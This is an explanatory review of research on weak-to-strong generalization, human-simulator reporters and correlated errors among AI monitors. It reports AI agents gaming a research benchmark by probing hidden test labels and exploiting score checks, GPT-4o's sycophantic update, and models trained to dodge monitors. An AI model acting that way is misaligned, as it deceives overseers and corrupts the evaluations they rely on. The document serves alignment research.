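A thousand human inspectors have somewhat different weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, and a thief can't be sure who will be on duty. If one human simulator replaces them all, a trick that works once will work everywhere. The difference is limited because people share many blind spots, and a good enough fake would fool all thousand inspectors. But replacing them also removes the chance that one of them knows enough about cameras to spot a fake.

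Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two checkers. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 5% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.7% do. Two copies of the same human simulator have a correlation of 1, so 5% get past both, the same as with one checker.

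Present-day models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models and found that, in the worst case, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped only a little. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

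They also devised a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. However, the test misses consistent errors, and a human simulator's errors would often be consistent, since a person who wrongly thinks the diamond is safe also denies that it is gone.

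This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These findings are good evidence that models share errors, but they are poor evidence of human simulation, because models that learned the same mistakes from similar training data would show the same pattern as models that were getting better at predicting people.

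### Putting the simulator in charge

The harm can spread when developers use a human simulator to train or supervise other AIs. Developers often score an AI's outputs with a reward model, which is a model trained to stand in for human judges. The backflipping robot was trained with one. Where a reward model has more accurate information than its judges, it is a human simulator by design. An AI trained on its scores then learns to satisfy a simulated person, even where that person is wrong.

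The most direct test of this is in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to match human judgments, then asked people to check the models' answers under time limits. People approved more answers after the training, though the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

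But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they caution in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their own evidence isn't comprehensive. The effect may still be real, but the original figures don't reliably measure its size.

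Better evidence comes from a product that many people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

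Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both measured whether users were pleased. This is a case of harm from rewarding approval, but it may not have involved a human simulator, because OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the model knew better than its answers suggested.

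Developers can also use a model as a monitor that reads another AI's actions and flags the harmful ones. Suppose the AI takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a person who read them all would catch 60. A human simulator would catch the same 60, which helps because nobody has time to read a million actions. But it would miss the other 40, and so would a person who double-checked its work. A second monitor that also catches 60% of harmful actions, but whose errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, would catch about 24 of those 40.

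All of this can happen even if the AI has learned nothing about its monitor. But if developers also train the AI to avoid being flagged, they penalize the 60 kinds of harmful action that a person would notice but not the other 40.

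## How is weak-to-strong generalization related to eliciting latent knowledge?

A thought experiment can't settle whether training will produce a human simulator. A direct test would need a model that knows more than the people labeling its data, and researchers would need some other way to find out the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gets around this by replacing the people with a small, weak model that labels data for a much stronger one. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can see whether the strong model learned the truth or the weak model's mistakes.

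### Three models and one score

Burns and colleagues take language models already trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune them, training them a little further on a particular task. They first fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on true labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong, and they fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy's accuracy is the ceiling, which stands in for everything the large model knows about the task.

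The student might learn to imitate the supervisor, errors included, since the training rewards this. But it may also do better than its supervisor, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to get the model to report a judgment it can already make, rather than teach it to judge code.

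Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that simulated the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so its PGR would be 0. A student that matched the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0.

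The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest needed about ten million times as much computing power for its initial training as the smallest. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less of the gap when they were trained as reward models for a chatbot.

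A middling PGR doesn't show how much a student imitates its supervisor. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor gets 60 right. One student gets the same 60 right and corrects 10 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes. Another corrects 25 of the mistakes but makes 15 new ones. Both get 70 right, but the first repeats 30 of the supervisor's mistakes and the second only 15.

A student can also have a good PGR and still perform worse than the large model did before weak training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, point out that Burns and colleagues compare the student with its supervisor but not with this original model. If the original model would have got 75%, a student that gets 70% has become worse, even though its PGR is 0.5. Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalization as real only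 if the student beats the original model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes comparing the student with the large model trained directly on whatever true labels are available. If that model makes fewer errors than the student, the developers would do better to skip the weak supervisor.

### One problem, two standards

In both weak-to-strong generalization and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a judge who knows less than a model has to draw out what the model already knows. Burns and colleagues present their set-up as a "general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". In it, a small model takes the place of the human judge, and a large model takes the place of the predictor and its reporter. In a footnote, they equate learning to imitate the supervisor with learning the human simulator.

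The student has a harder test than the vault's reporter in one respect. The vault's designers ask people to label only easy cases, but the weak supervisor also labels hard cases and gets many of them wrong. Any mistakes the student can predict will favor imitating the supervisor over answering correctly.

The bigger difference is in what counts as success. Christiano and colleagues want a training method for which they can't think of a single counterexample, and it must not need many more resources than ordinary training. Christiano conceded in *My research methodology* that avoiding every plausible story of serious failure is a much higher bar and may be impossible. In the 2021 report, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

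Weak-to-strong research instead tests whether a method gets better answers on average from the models that training actually produces. One bad result lowers the average but doesn't rule the method out.

Collin Burns, the first author of the 2023 paper, argued for this approach in 2022. He wanted to make language models honest even when they know more than people do. He saw this problem as similar to ELK, except that he was happy to take a "non-worst-case" view of it. He suspected that a solution would have to exploit regularities that real neural networks have. ELK's builder can't rely on such a regularity, because the breaker can always describe a network without it.

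Theory is quick and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, can address problems that existing models are too weak to show. Experiments measure how often a method works, and other researchers can then try to improve on the result.

AI models can also do this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat comparisons. The AI agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that their best method also scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, they found no significant improvement. An average score may hold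 only for the models tested, unlike a counterexample on paper, which would apply to models of any size.

### What the relaxation assumes

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions behind a plan to align AI with weak-to-strong methods. They don't think these are necessarily true, and say that researchers should test them or prepare for them to fail:

- **No deceptive base model.** Before fine-tuning, the model is highly intelligent but has no long-term goals of its own, so it isn't trying to mislead its trainers.
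- **Natural concepts.** The model has a concept such as honesty that people would endorse if they understood everything it does, and the concept is natural enough to the model that training can draw it out.
- **Sufficient robustness.** Either the concept holds up when another system optimizes hard against it, or a small amount of optimization is enough.
- **A moderate capability gap.** The first models able to automate alignment research are only moderately superhuman. For example, the supervisor and student might differ by a factor of at most 10,000 in effective computing power.
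- **Gradual progress.** Somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to help solve the rest of the problem before superintelligence arrives.
- **No need to settle human values first.** People can make a research model safe enough to use without first answering the hard philosophical questions about what they want.

Christiano and colleagues largely share the last assumption. They hope that if AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. But in ELK, the builder can't count on the other five. In one of the breaker's stories, the best way to predict the world doesn't use familiar concepts like diamonds and robbers. This ontology mismatch contradicts the assumption of natural concepts.

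Even if truth is a natural concept to the model, training could still produce a human simulator, because what the judges believe could be just as natural a concept. The weak-to-strong plan needs honesty to be easier to learn than simulating the judges, or at least needs researchers to have some way to make training favor honesty.

### Does a rare failure matter?

The most serious objection to judging methods by their average accuracy is that a system searching through plans can pick one of the few that the reporter misjudges. In the earlier vault example, 10 plans out of 10,000 tampered with the camera. A reporter that misjudged only those 10 would be 99.9% accurate. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 100%, its PGR would be (99.9 − 60) / (100 − 60), or more than 0.99. A system that searched all the plans would still pick one of the 10, because they look best.

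*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* helps to explain when this objection applies. Rare bad plans matter when a search favors them. But gradient descent doesn't select for models that will betray their developers, so the risk in training depends on how common those models are. If half of the models it might find were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

This is a good reason to care how often training produces a human simulator, which experiments can help us find out. It is a weaker defense of PGR, because PGR averages over questions. If ten training runs all produced the same 99.9% accurate reporter, the average would be excellent, but none of the reporters would be safe to use in the vault.

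The average also depends on which questions go into it. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods for getting truthful answers from a model with either no labels or labels for easy cases only. They made the tests more realistic by adding distracting features, making one kind of example rare, and including questions with no factual answer. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. Most methods sorted political claims by political leaning rather than by truth, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the true labels. They didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but a weak-to-strong student's PGR could also be misleadingly high on an ordinary benchmark that lacks these difficulties.

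Burns and colleagues reply that their plan doesn't require a reporter that can withstand unlimited search. They want to align one model, the first that can automate alignment research, just well enough for it to do that research safely. They would train it with weak-to-strong methods among others, then check it by trying to provoke failures and by inspecting its internals. The model would then work on aligning much more capable systems. Ideally, what they elicit from it would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. Failing that, people could question it by hand. They would then compare only a few plans, and in the vault example a search that drew ten plans chose a tampering one only about 1% of the time.

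This reply combines two hopes that optimists had in 2021, that honest answers would be easy to get and that weaker AIs would help solve the problem first. Burns and colleagues need honest answers to be easy to get only until weaker AIs can realistically help. Anthropic now makes a similar case, arguing that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train automated researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether a research project is well scoped.

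The reply is partly reasonable, but research can also be a search. Anthropic's nine agents could submit as many methods as they liked, and they found several ways to score well without drawing out what the strong model knew. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. If a future research model proposes thousands of ways to align its successor and people keep the one that looks best, the objection about rare failures applies to the choice of research as well. The objection would be weaker if people could check those proposals as easily as the researchers checked the agents' entries.

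### When can weak labels draw out the truth?

Somerstep and colleagues prove that weak supervision can elicit latent knowledge under certain conditions. In one of their examples, a strong model is taught to talk like a pirate by a weak model that already does so but gets its facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model replies in pirate speech that it was John Wayne, though it was Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the pirate speech without learning the weak model's factual errors.

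In their mathematical model, the strong model contains several concepts, such as "pirate" and "ordinary assistant". It draws on concept *k* with probability *αₖ*, in which case the answer to a question *x* is *βₖ·x* plus random noise, where *βₖ* is a list of weights. The right answers come from one target concept, *k\**. The supervisor uses this concept but applies it badly, because either its weights are off (bias) or its answers contain extra random noise.

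Simply fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's answers works poorly. Let *ε*²<sub>weak</sub> be the supervisor's squared bias and *ε*²<sub>strong</sub> that of the original strong model, and let *η* measure how strongly training holds the student close to the original. The student's expected squared error is then at least

(1/(1 + *η*))² *ε*²<sub>weak</sub> + (*η*/(1 + *η*))² *ε*²<sub>strong</sub>

plus a further term that is never negative. With *η* = 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With a very large *η*, it barely learns the new task. With *η* = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of each squared bias. More labels from the same supervisor don't remove this error.

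Somerstep and colleagues therefore use the weak answers as hints. They put several of them in the strong model's prompt, ask it to answer a training question afresh, and then fine-tune it on its own new answers. The examples convey that the answer should sound like a pirate, while the facts come from the strong model. When they tried this with GPT-3.5, it named Paul Newman, in pirate speech. They prove that the error after this refinement is at most a constant times

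*dσ*²/*n* + Σ<sub>*k*≠*k\**</sub> (*αₖ*/*αₖ\**) *e*<sup>−*mρ*</sup>

where *d* is the number of weights in each concept, *σ*² is the noise, *n* is the number of refined answers, *m* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *ρ* is how much each example reveals about the concept. Suppose the strong model starts out 99% ordinary assistant and 1% pirate, and *ρ* is 0.5. With no examples the second term is 99. With 10 examples it falls to about 0.67, and with 20 to about 0.004. A worse supervisor makes *ρ* smaller, so the model needs more examples, but the term still shrinks toward zero.

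Refinement also did well in experiments. Somerstep and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to teach the pirate style to the stronger GPT-4o-mini, then scored GPT-4o-mini's answers to factual questions out of 10. Refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. Passing the weak labels through a model of intermediate strength scored higher for style (8.42) but only 3.79 for content. Mixing the weak answers with the strong model's own, which stood in for the confidence term that Burns and colleagues used, scored 7.92 for content but only 2.38 for style.

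The proof assumes that the strong model already contains the target concept, so the latent knowledge is there from the start. It also assumes that the concepts don't overlap and that the supervisor's answers don't resemble any concept except the target. Finally, it assumes that the strong model treats the examples in its prompt as independent evidence about which concept is in use, which Somerstep and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

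The condition on the supervisor's answers excludes the human simulator. If the strong model also contained the concept "a pirate who gets film trivia wrong in the way this supervisor does", a biased supervisor's answers would fit that concept better than they fit the target, a well-informed pirate. The inference that favors "pirate" over "ordinary assistant" would then favor the simulator over the target, and more examples would make the model more confident in the wrong choice. Purely random errors wouldn't cause this problem. The theorem therefore shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge when the student has no good model of its supervisor's mistakes, but it doesn't cover the case where the student has one.

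More recent theory assumes that the strong model starts with less knowledge but has a better supervisor. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a strong model that is a simple two-layer network. The task depends on a single feature, and the network starts with the search for it narrowed to *s* of *d* dimensions. Awano and Suzuki prove that many small training steps on a weak supervisor's outputs can find the feature, using a number of examples that grows as *s*<sup>3/2</sup> and doesn't depend on *d*. If *s* is 100 and *d* is 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least 10,000 for a learner that has to search every dimension (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). But the supervisor must already be nearly right, and the proof guarantees only that the strong model's error will fall to about the supervisor's. This explains how weak labels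 could draw out a skill with few examples, but not how a strong model would come to correct a supervisor who is often fooled.

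## What do weak-to-strong experiments show about imitating the supervisor?

Students in weak-to-strong experiments copy some of their supervisors' mistakes and correct others. How many they copy depends a good deal on how easy the mistakes are to predict. Researchers can't determine the amount of copying from performance gap recovered (PGR) alone, so they have also measured it more directly.

### Learning the task, then the mistakes

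With unlimited training data, a student that fits the weak labels should become a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of 0. Real students train briefly on limited data, and in 2023 Burns and colleagues found that many were most accurate partway through training. Accuracy on the true labels usually rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the student had seen every training example once.

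This overfitting is unusual. Models normally overfit by memorizing particular examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. These students got worse during the first pass, when every example was new, apparently because they were learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that held across examples.

To measure how much performance students lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues compared each student at the end of training with the same student at its best point during training. Stopping at the best point raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and about 15 on language tasks. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because finding the best point requires true labels. They could stop when the student best predicts weak labels it hasn't trained on, but on language tasks this left PGR about 10 points lower than stopping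 at the best point.

Later theory describes the same two phases. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple image-style network that learns from an even simpler one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but too much training can then make the student worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long on weak labels, based on proofs and experiments with language models.

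### How often students side with a mistaken supervisor

A simple way to look for copying is to count how often the student and supervisor give the same answer on test questions. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the student agrees with it on 85. At most 70 of those agreements can be on questions the supervisor got right, so the student must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

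Burns and colleagues found this pattern in language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. Agreement with the supervisor was consistently high after ordinary training, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. But a shared mistake is not always copied, because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, even if they went wrong for different reasons.

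The confidence loss is an extra term in the training loss that rewards a student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

The most surprising result was that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and nobody stopped their training early. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. Earlier researchers had similar difficulty training one model to reproduce another's predictions. But lower agreement could mean either that a large student couldn't learn the mistakes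 or that it had a stronger tendency to give the right answer.

Larger students don't always recover a larger share of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own ceiling, a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). In chess, PGR fell as students got larger, partly because a larger student has a higher ceiling. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labeling data for the next, helped in chess, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

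*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures copying in openly available models. It pairs four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trains them on 15 language tasks. The average accuracies were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak training | 82.5% |
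| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These figures give a PGR of about 0.46. The student also beat its own earlier accuracy, which is the stricter test that Somerstep and colleagues proposed.

The results are more informative on questions where the supervisor and the student trained on true labels disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong on these questions, the weakly trained student gave the right answer 71.9% of the time and the supervisor's wrong answer about 28% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly trained student gave the supervisor's answer 42.2% of the time. It therefore matched its supervisor more often when the supervisor was right. Some of what it learned was also new knowledge, since training on true labels hadn't produced those correct answers.

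Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were initially less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

A strong model can also be confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots without copying the supervisor. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines four ways of training models on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. How closely the strong model's confidence followed the weak model's helped somewhat to predict where failures would occur, but didn't explain them by itself. The variability of the strong model's own confidence predicted failures better.

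Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels may make correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even when its own answers contain the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the internal activity of strong models. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had already been trained on weak labels. Full training on true labels reached 82%. Reading correct answers with this classifier still required true labels.

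### Predictable mistakes and random ones

In their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues ran three tests of how the kind of mistake a supervisor makes affects whether the student copies it. The first used simple linear classifiers, which let them control exactly what the student could imitate. The classifiers' inputs were a language model's internal representations of science questions, which are long lists of numbers called features. The student could use all the features, while each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's answers perfectly.

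These students did hardly any better than their supervisors. They agreed with the weak labels at a rate well above the supervisors' accuracy, so they were learning the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement didn't quite reach 100%, probably because the students had limited data and training slightly discouraged large weights.

The researchers then flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, which were about 58% to 85% correct. This time the students did much better than the labels they trained on, because a student with enough examples can average out random flips. When the researchers added random flips to the 300-feature supervisor's answers, the student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's predictable mistakes, so it ended up close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

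Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this behavior. Consider a student that learns the best linear fit to its supervisor's answers from unlimited data. Divide the supervisor's error *e* into a part that the student can represent, *e*<sub>in</sub>, and a part that it can't. The student's average squared error is then

*A* + ‖*e*<sub>in</sub>‖²

where *A* is the error that the student would have had even with true labels. It inherits the first part of the supervisor's error in full and filters out the rest. If it can represent both the truth and the supervisor's answers, it can also represent the difference between them, so it inherits the whole error and gains nothing.

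A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate its student will be. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. They also construct two situations in which the true answers differ but every supervisor and student gives the same answers in both. A student does better than its supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without some true labels, nobody could tell which situation they were in.

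However, a student that can imitate its supervisor won't always do so when data is limited. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student that fits every weak label exactly and could represent its supervisor's rule perfectly. The supervisor is barely better than a coin toss. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy on new questions approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but stays at chance if it has too few.

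This works because the student has far more features than training examples, and the feature that determines the truth stands out more in its representation than in the supervisor's. The student can fit the supervisor's mistakes using many minor features that hardly affect its answers to new questions. The proof depends on very idealized data, but it shows that a student able to imitate its supervisor won't necessarily do so. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most other explanations rely on the student having more capacity than its supervisor, being more strongly discouraged from complicated solutions, or stopping training early.

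Burns and colleagues next tested language models, using several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model but different mistakes. They mislabeled the longest prompts in one set, the shortest in another, and a random selection in a third. In other sets, they mislabeled the questions on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence.

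Results varied widely with the kind of mistakes in the labels, even though every set of labels was equally accurate. When the mistakes came from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then learned the mistakes. When the mistakes followed a rule about long prompts, students learned them much faster. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

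More recent experiments, including some on other kinds of training, also find that consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trains small language models on a mix of correct and incorrect mathematics. When the errors were random, the models preferred the correct solution in 74.5% of test pairs. When the errors were equally common but all followed one coherent false rule, the models preferred the correct solution in only 47.2%. When 60% of the examples followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

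The models may have given the correct answer simply because it was the most common one, and not because of any special tendency toward truth. Random errors produce many different wrong answers, each of them rare, whereas errors that follow a coherent rule concentrate on a single wrong answer.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts. An OLMo-family model initially solved 16.2% of problems on the first try. Training with a grader that randomly accepted 20% of wrong answers raised this to 89.7%, while a grader that always accepted answers within 10% of the correct number raised it to only 54.3%. But consistent mistakes did little harm when the grader was too strict. A model trained with a grader that rejected correct answers containing a particular formatting mark still scored 93%, presumably because the model could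 solve the problem without using the mark.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their last test, Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as possible. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. The student could now copy the verdict without having to predict the supervisor's mistakes, but it still had all its own knowledge about the questions.

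| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Training with the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With ordinary training, the students became almost exactly as accurate as their supervisors. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but failed on most, and its results varied so much that the average of 0.046 is not clearly different from zero.

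This test shows that students don't automatically choose the truth when they know it and imitation is also easy, so at least some of the success in the original experiments seems to have depended on the supervisors' mistakes being hard to copy. The confidence loss, which had looked like the most promising remedy on language tasks, mostly stopped working once copying was trivial. But the test is artificial. Repeating a word from the prompt is much easier than working out what somebody would believe, so the test doesn't show that students can learn the harder skill.

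### Trying to make students copy less

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, replicated OpenAI's basic result. It used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion, on 25 datasets. Every model was almost perfect on four of them, and the student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

EleutherAI had less success improving on ordinary training. The confidence loss in effect replaces each weak label with an average of that label and the student's current yes-or-no answer. For example, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently says yes, an equal average sets the new target at 0.65, so the student trains toward "yes" even though the supervisor leaned toward "no". The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the statistical evidence for a real improvement was weak. Burns and colleagues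 had also found little benefit for models of roughly this size, so the result doesn't contradict their much larger gains with GPT-4.

EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. This should limit copying, because even a perfect imitation of the first student would be no worse than the first student. Neither two rounds of this nor discarding the weak labels that conflicted most with a classifier trained on the strong model's internal activity brought consistent improvement. The group suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

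That is not true of every task. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to teach grade-school math to a 70-billion-parameter one, and ordinary training recovered only 7% of the gap. They then asked the weak model each question ten times and kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer often enough. The strong model trained on these recovered 99%. Because the gap was less than six points, accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%.

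Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but eventually made the student worse, because it left too few hard questions to learn from. On a set of competition problems, the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by having the newly trained student answer them, keeping the answers it gave consistently, and training the strong model again. This raised accuracy on grade-school math to 81.5%, slightly above the accuracy from training on true labels. Their filter relies on the supervisor giving inconsistent answers when it is wrong, so it keeps a mistake that the supervisor makes all ten times.

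The strongest recent results come from Wen and colleagues. Their AI agents recovered 97% of the gap on chat comparisons, while human researchers recovered 23%. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

Several of the agents' methods work by deciding which weak labels to trust. One estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each question, from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model favors the same answer. It corrects the labels accordingly, trains the student, and uses the student to improve the estimates, which recovered 78% of the gap. Like a human simulator, this method models the supervisor's mistakes, but it uses that model to remove them rather than reproduce them. Another method recovered 75% by keeping only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the strong model already represents the questions.

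The best method also worked on math and coding. Anthropic reports that the runner-up recovered 75% of the gap on math but made the student worse at coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, and those answers were poor on code.

The label-correcting method brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, raising accuracy by half a point. The model's initial preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B with no reasoning first.

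The 97% figure probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat. With unlimited checks of their score, some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some also worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting the checks stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. The math and coding results are better evidence because the researchers applied finished methods to those tasks and allowed only their settings to change.

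Chen, Wen and Kirchner later had AI agents develop training methods against ten other problems, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for automated research, but it doesn't show whether weak-to-strong methods would also carry over to larger models.

### When the supervisors are people

Almost all these experiments use a small model as the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task with human supervisors who know less than the model. The task is to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five people averaged 60% on the test pairs, while a language model given true labels as examples reached 80%.

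The researchers also gave the model 48 examples labeled by people, and it failed to show its full ability. It reached 80% with a method that uses no human labels. This method searches for a set of consistent answers that the model can easily predict from one another, on the theory that these reflect a concept the model already has. The method can't find a concept if nothing leads the model to apply it. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

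Human labels did fail to draw out what the model could do in the blog experiment, but this is weak evidence that the model was imitating people. Only 53.8% of the human labels in its examples were correct, so they contained very little information about the task, and the researchers didn't report whether the model repeated the annotators' particular mistakes.

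## Can experiments with weak models tell us about superhuman ones?

Weak-to-strong experiments bear on superhuman models only by analogy. The inference goes roughly like this:

1. Strong models trained on a weak model's labels often become more accurate than their supervisor.
2. People's mistakes will be about as hard for a superhuman model to copy as a small model's mistakes are for today's students.
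3. The superhuman model's knowledge will be about as easy to draw out as theirs.
4. The results will still hold when the gap between supervisor and student is wider than any gap researchers have tested.

Experiments support the starting point on many tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the rest is open to doubt. They named two important ways their set-up differs from the real problem, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and warned that both could make their results look too good.

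### Are people easier to copy than small models?

Language models get much of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text written mostly by people. To predict it well, a model has to learn what people think and say, including what they get wrong. A future model trained on human labels may therefore start with a very good understanding of its supervisors. But nobody pretrained GPT-4 to predict the answers of the small models that supervised it, so it had to learn their mistakes mostly from the labels. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. They suspect imitation is less of a problem in their experiments than it will be for superhuman models.

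Model size may even have opposite effects in the two cases. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that larger models were generally more likely to repeat human ones. It tested models on 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The decline in truthfulness with size is what one would expect if the models had learned the false answers from human text.

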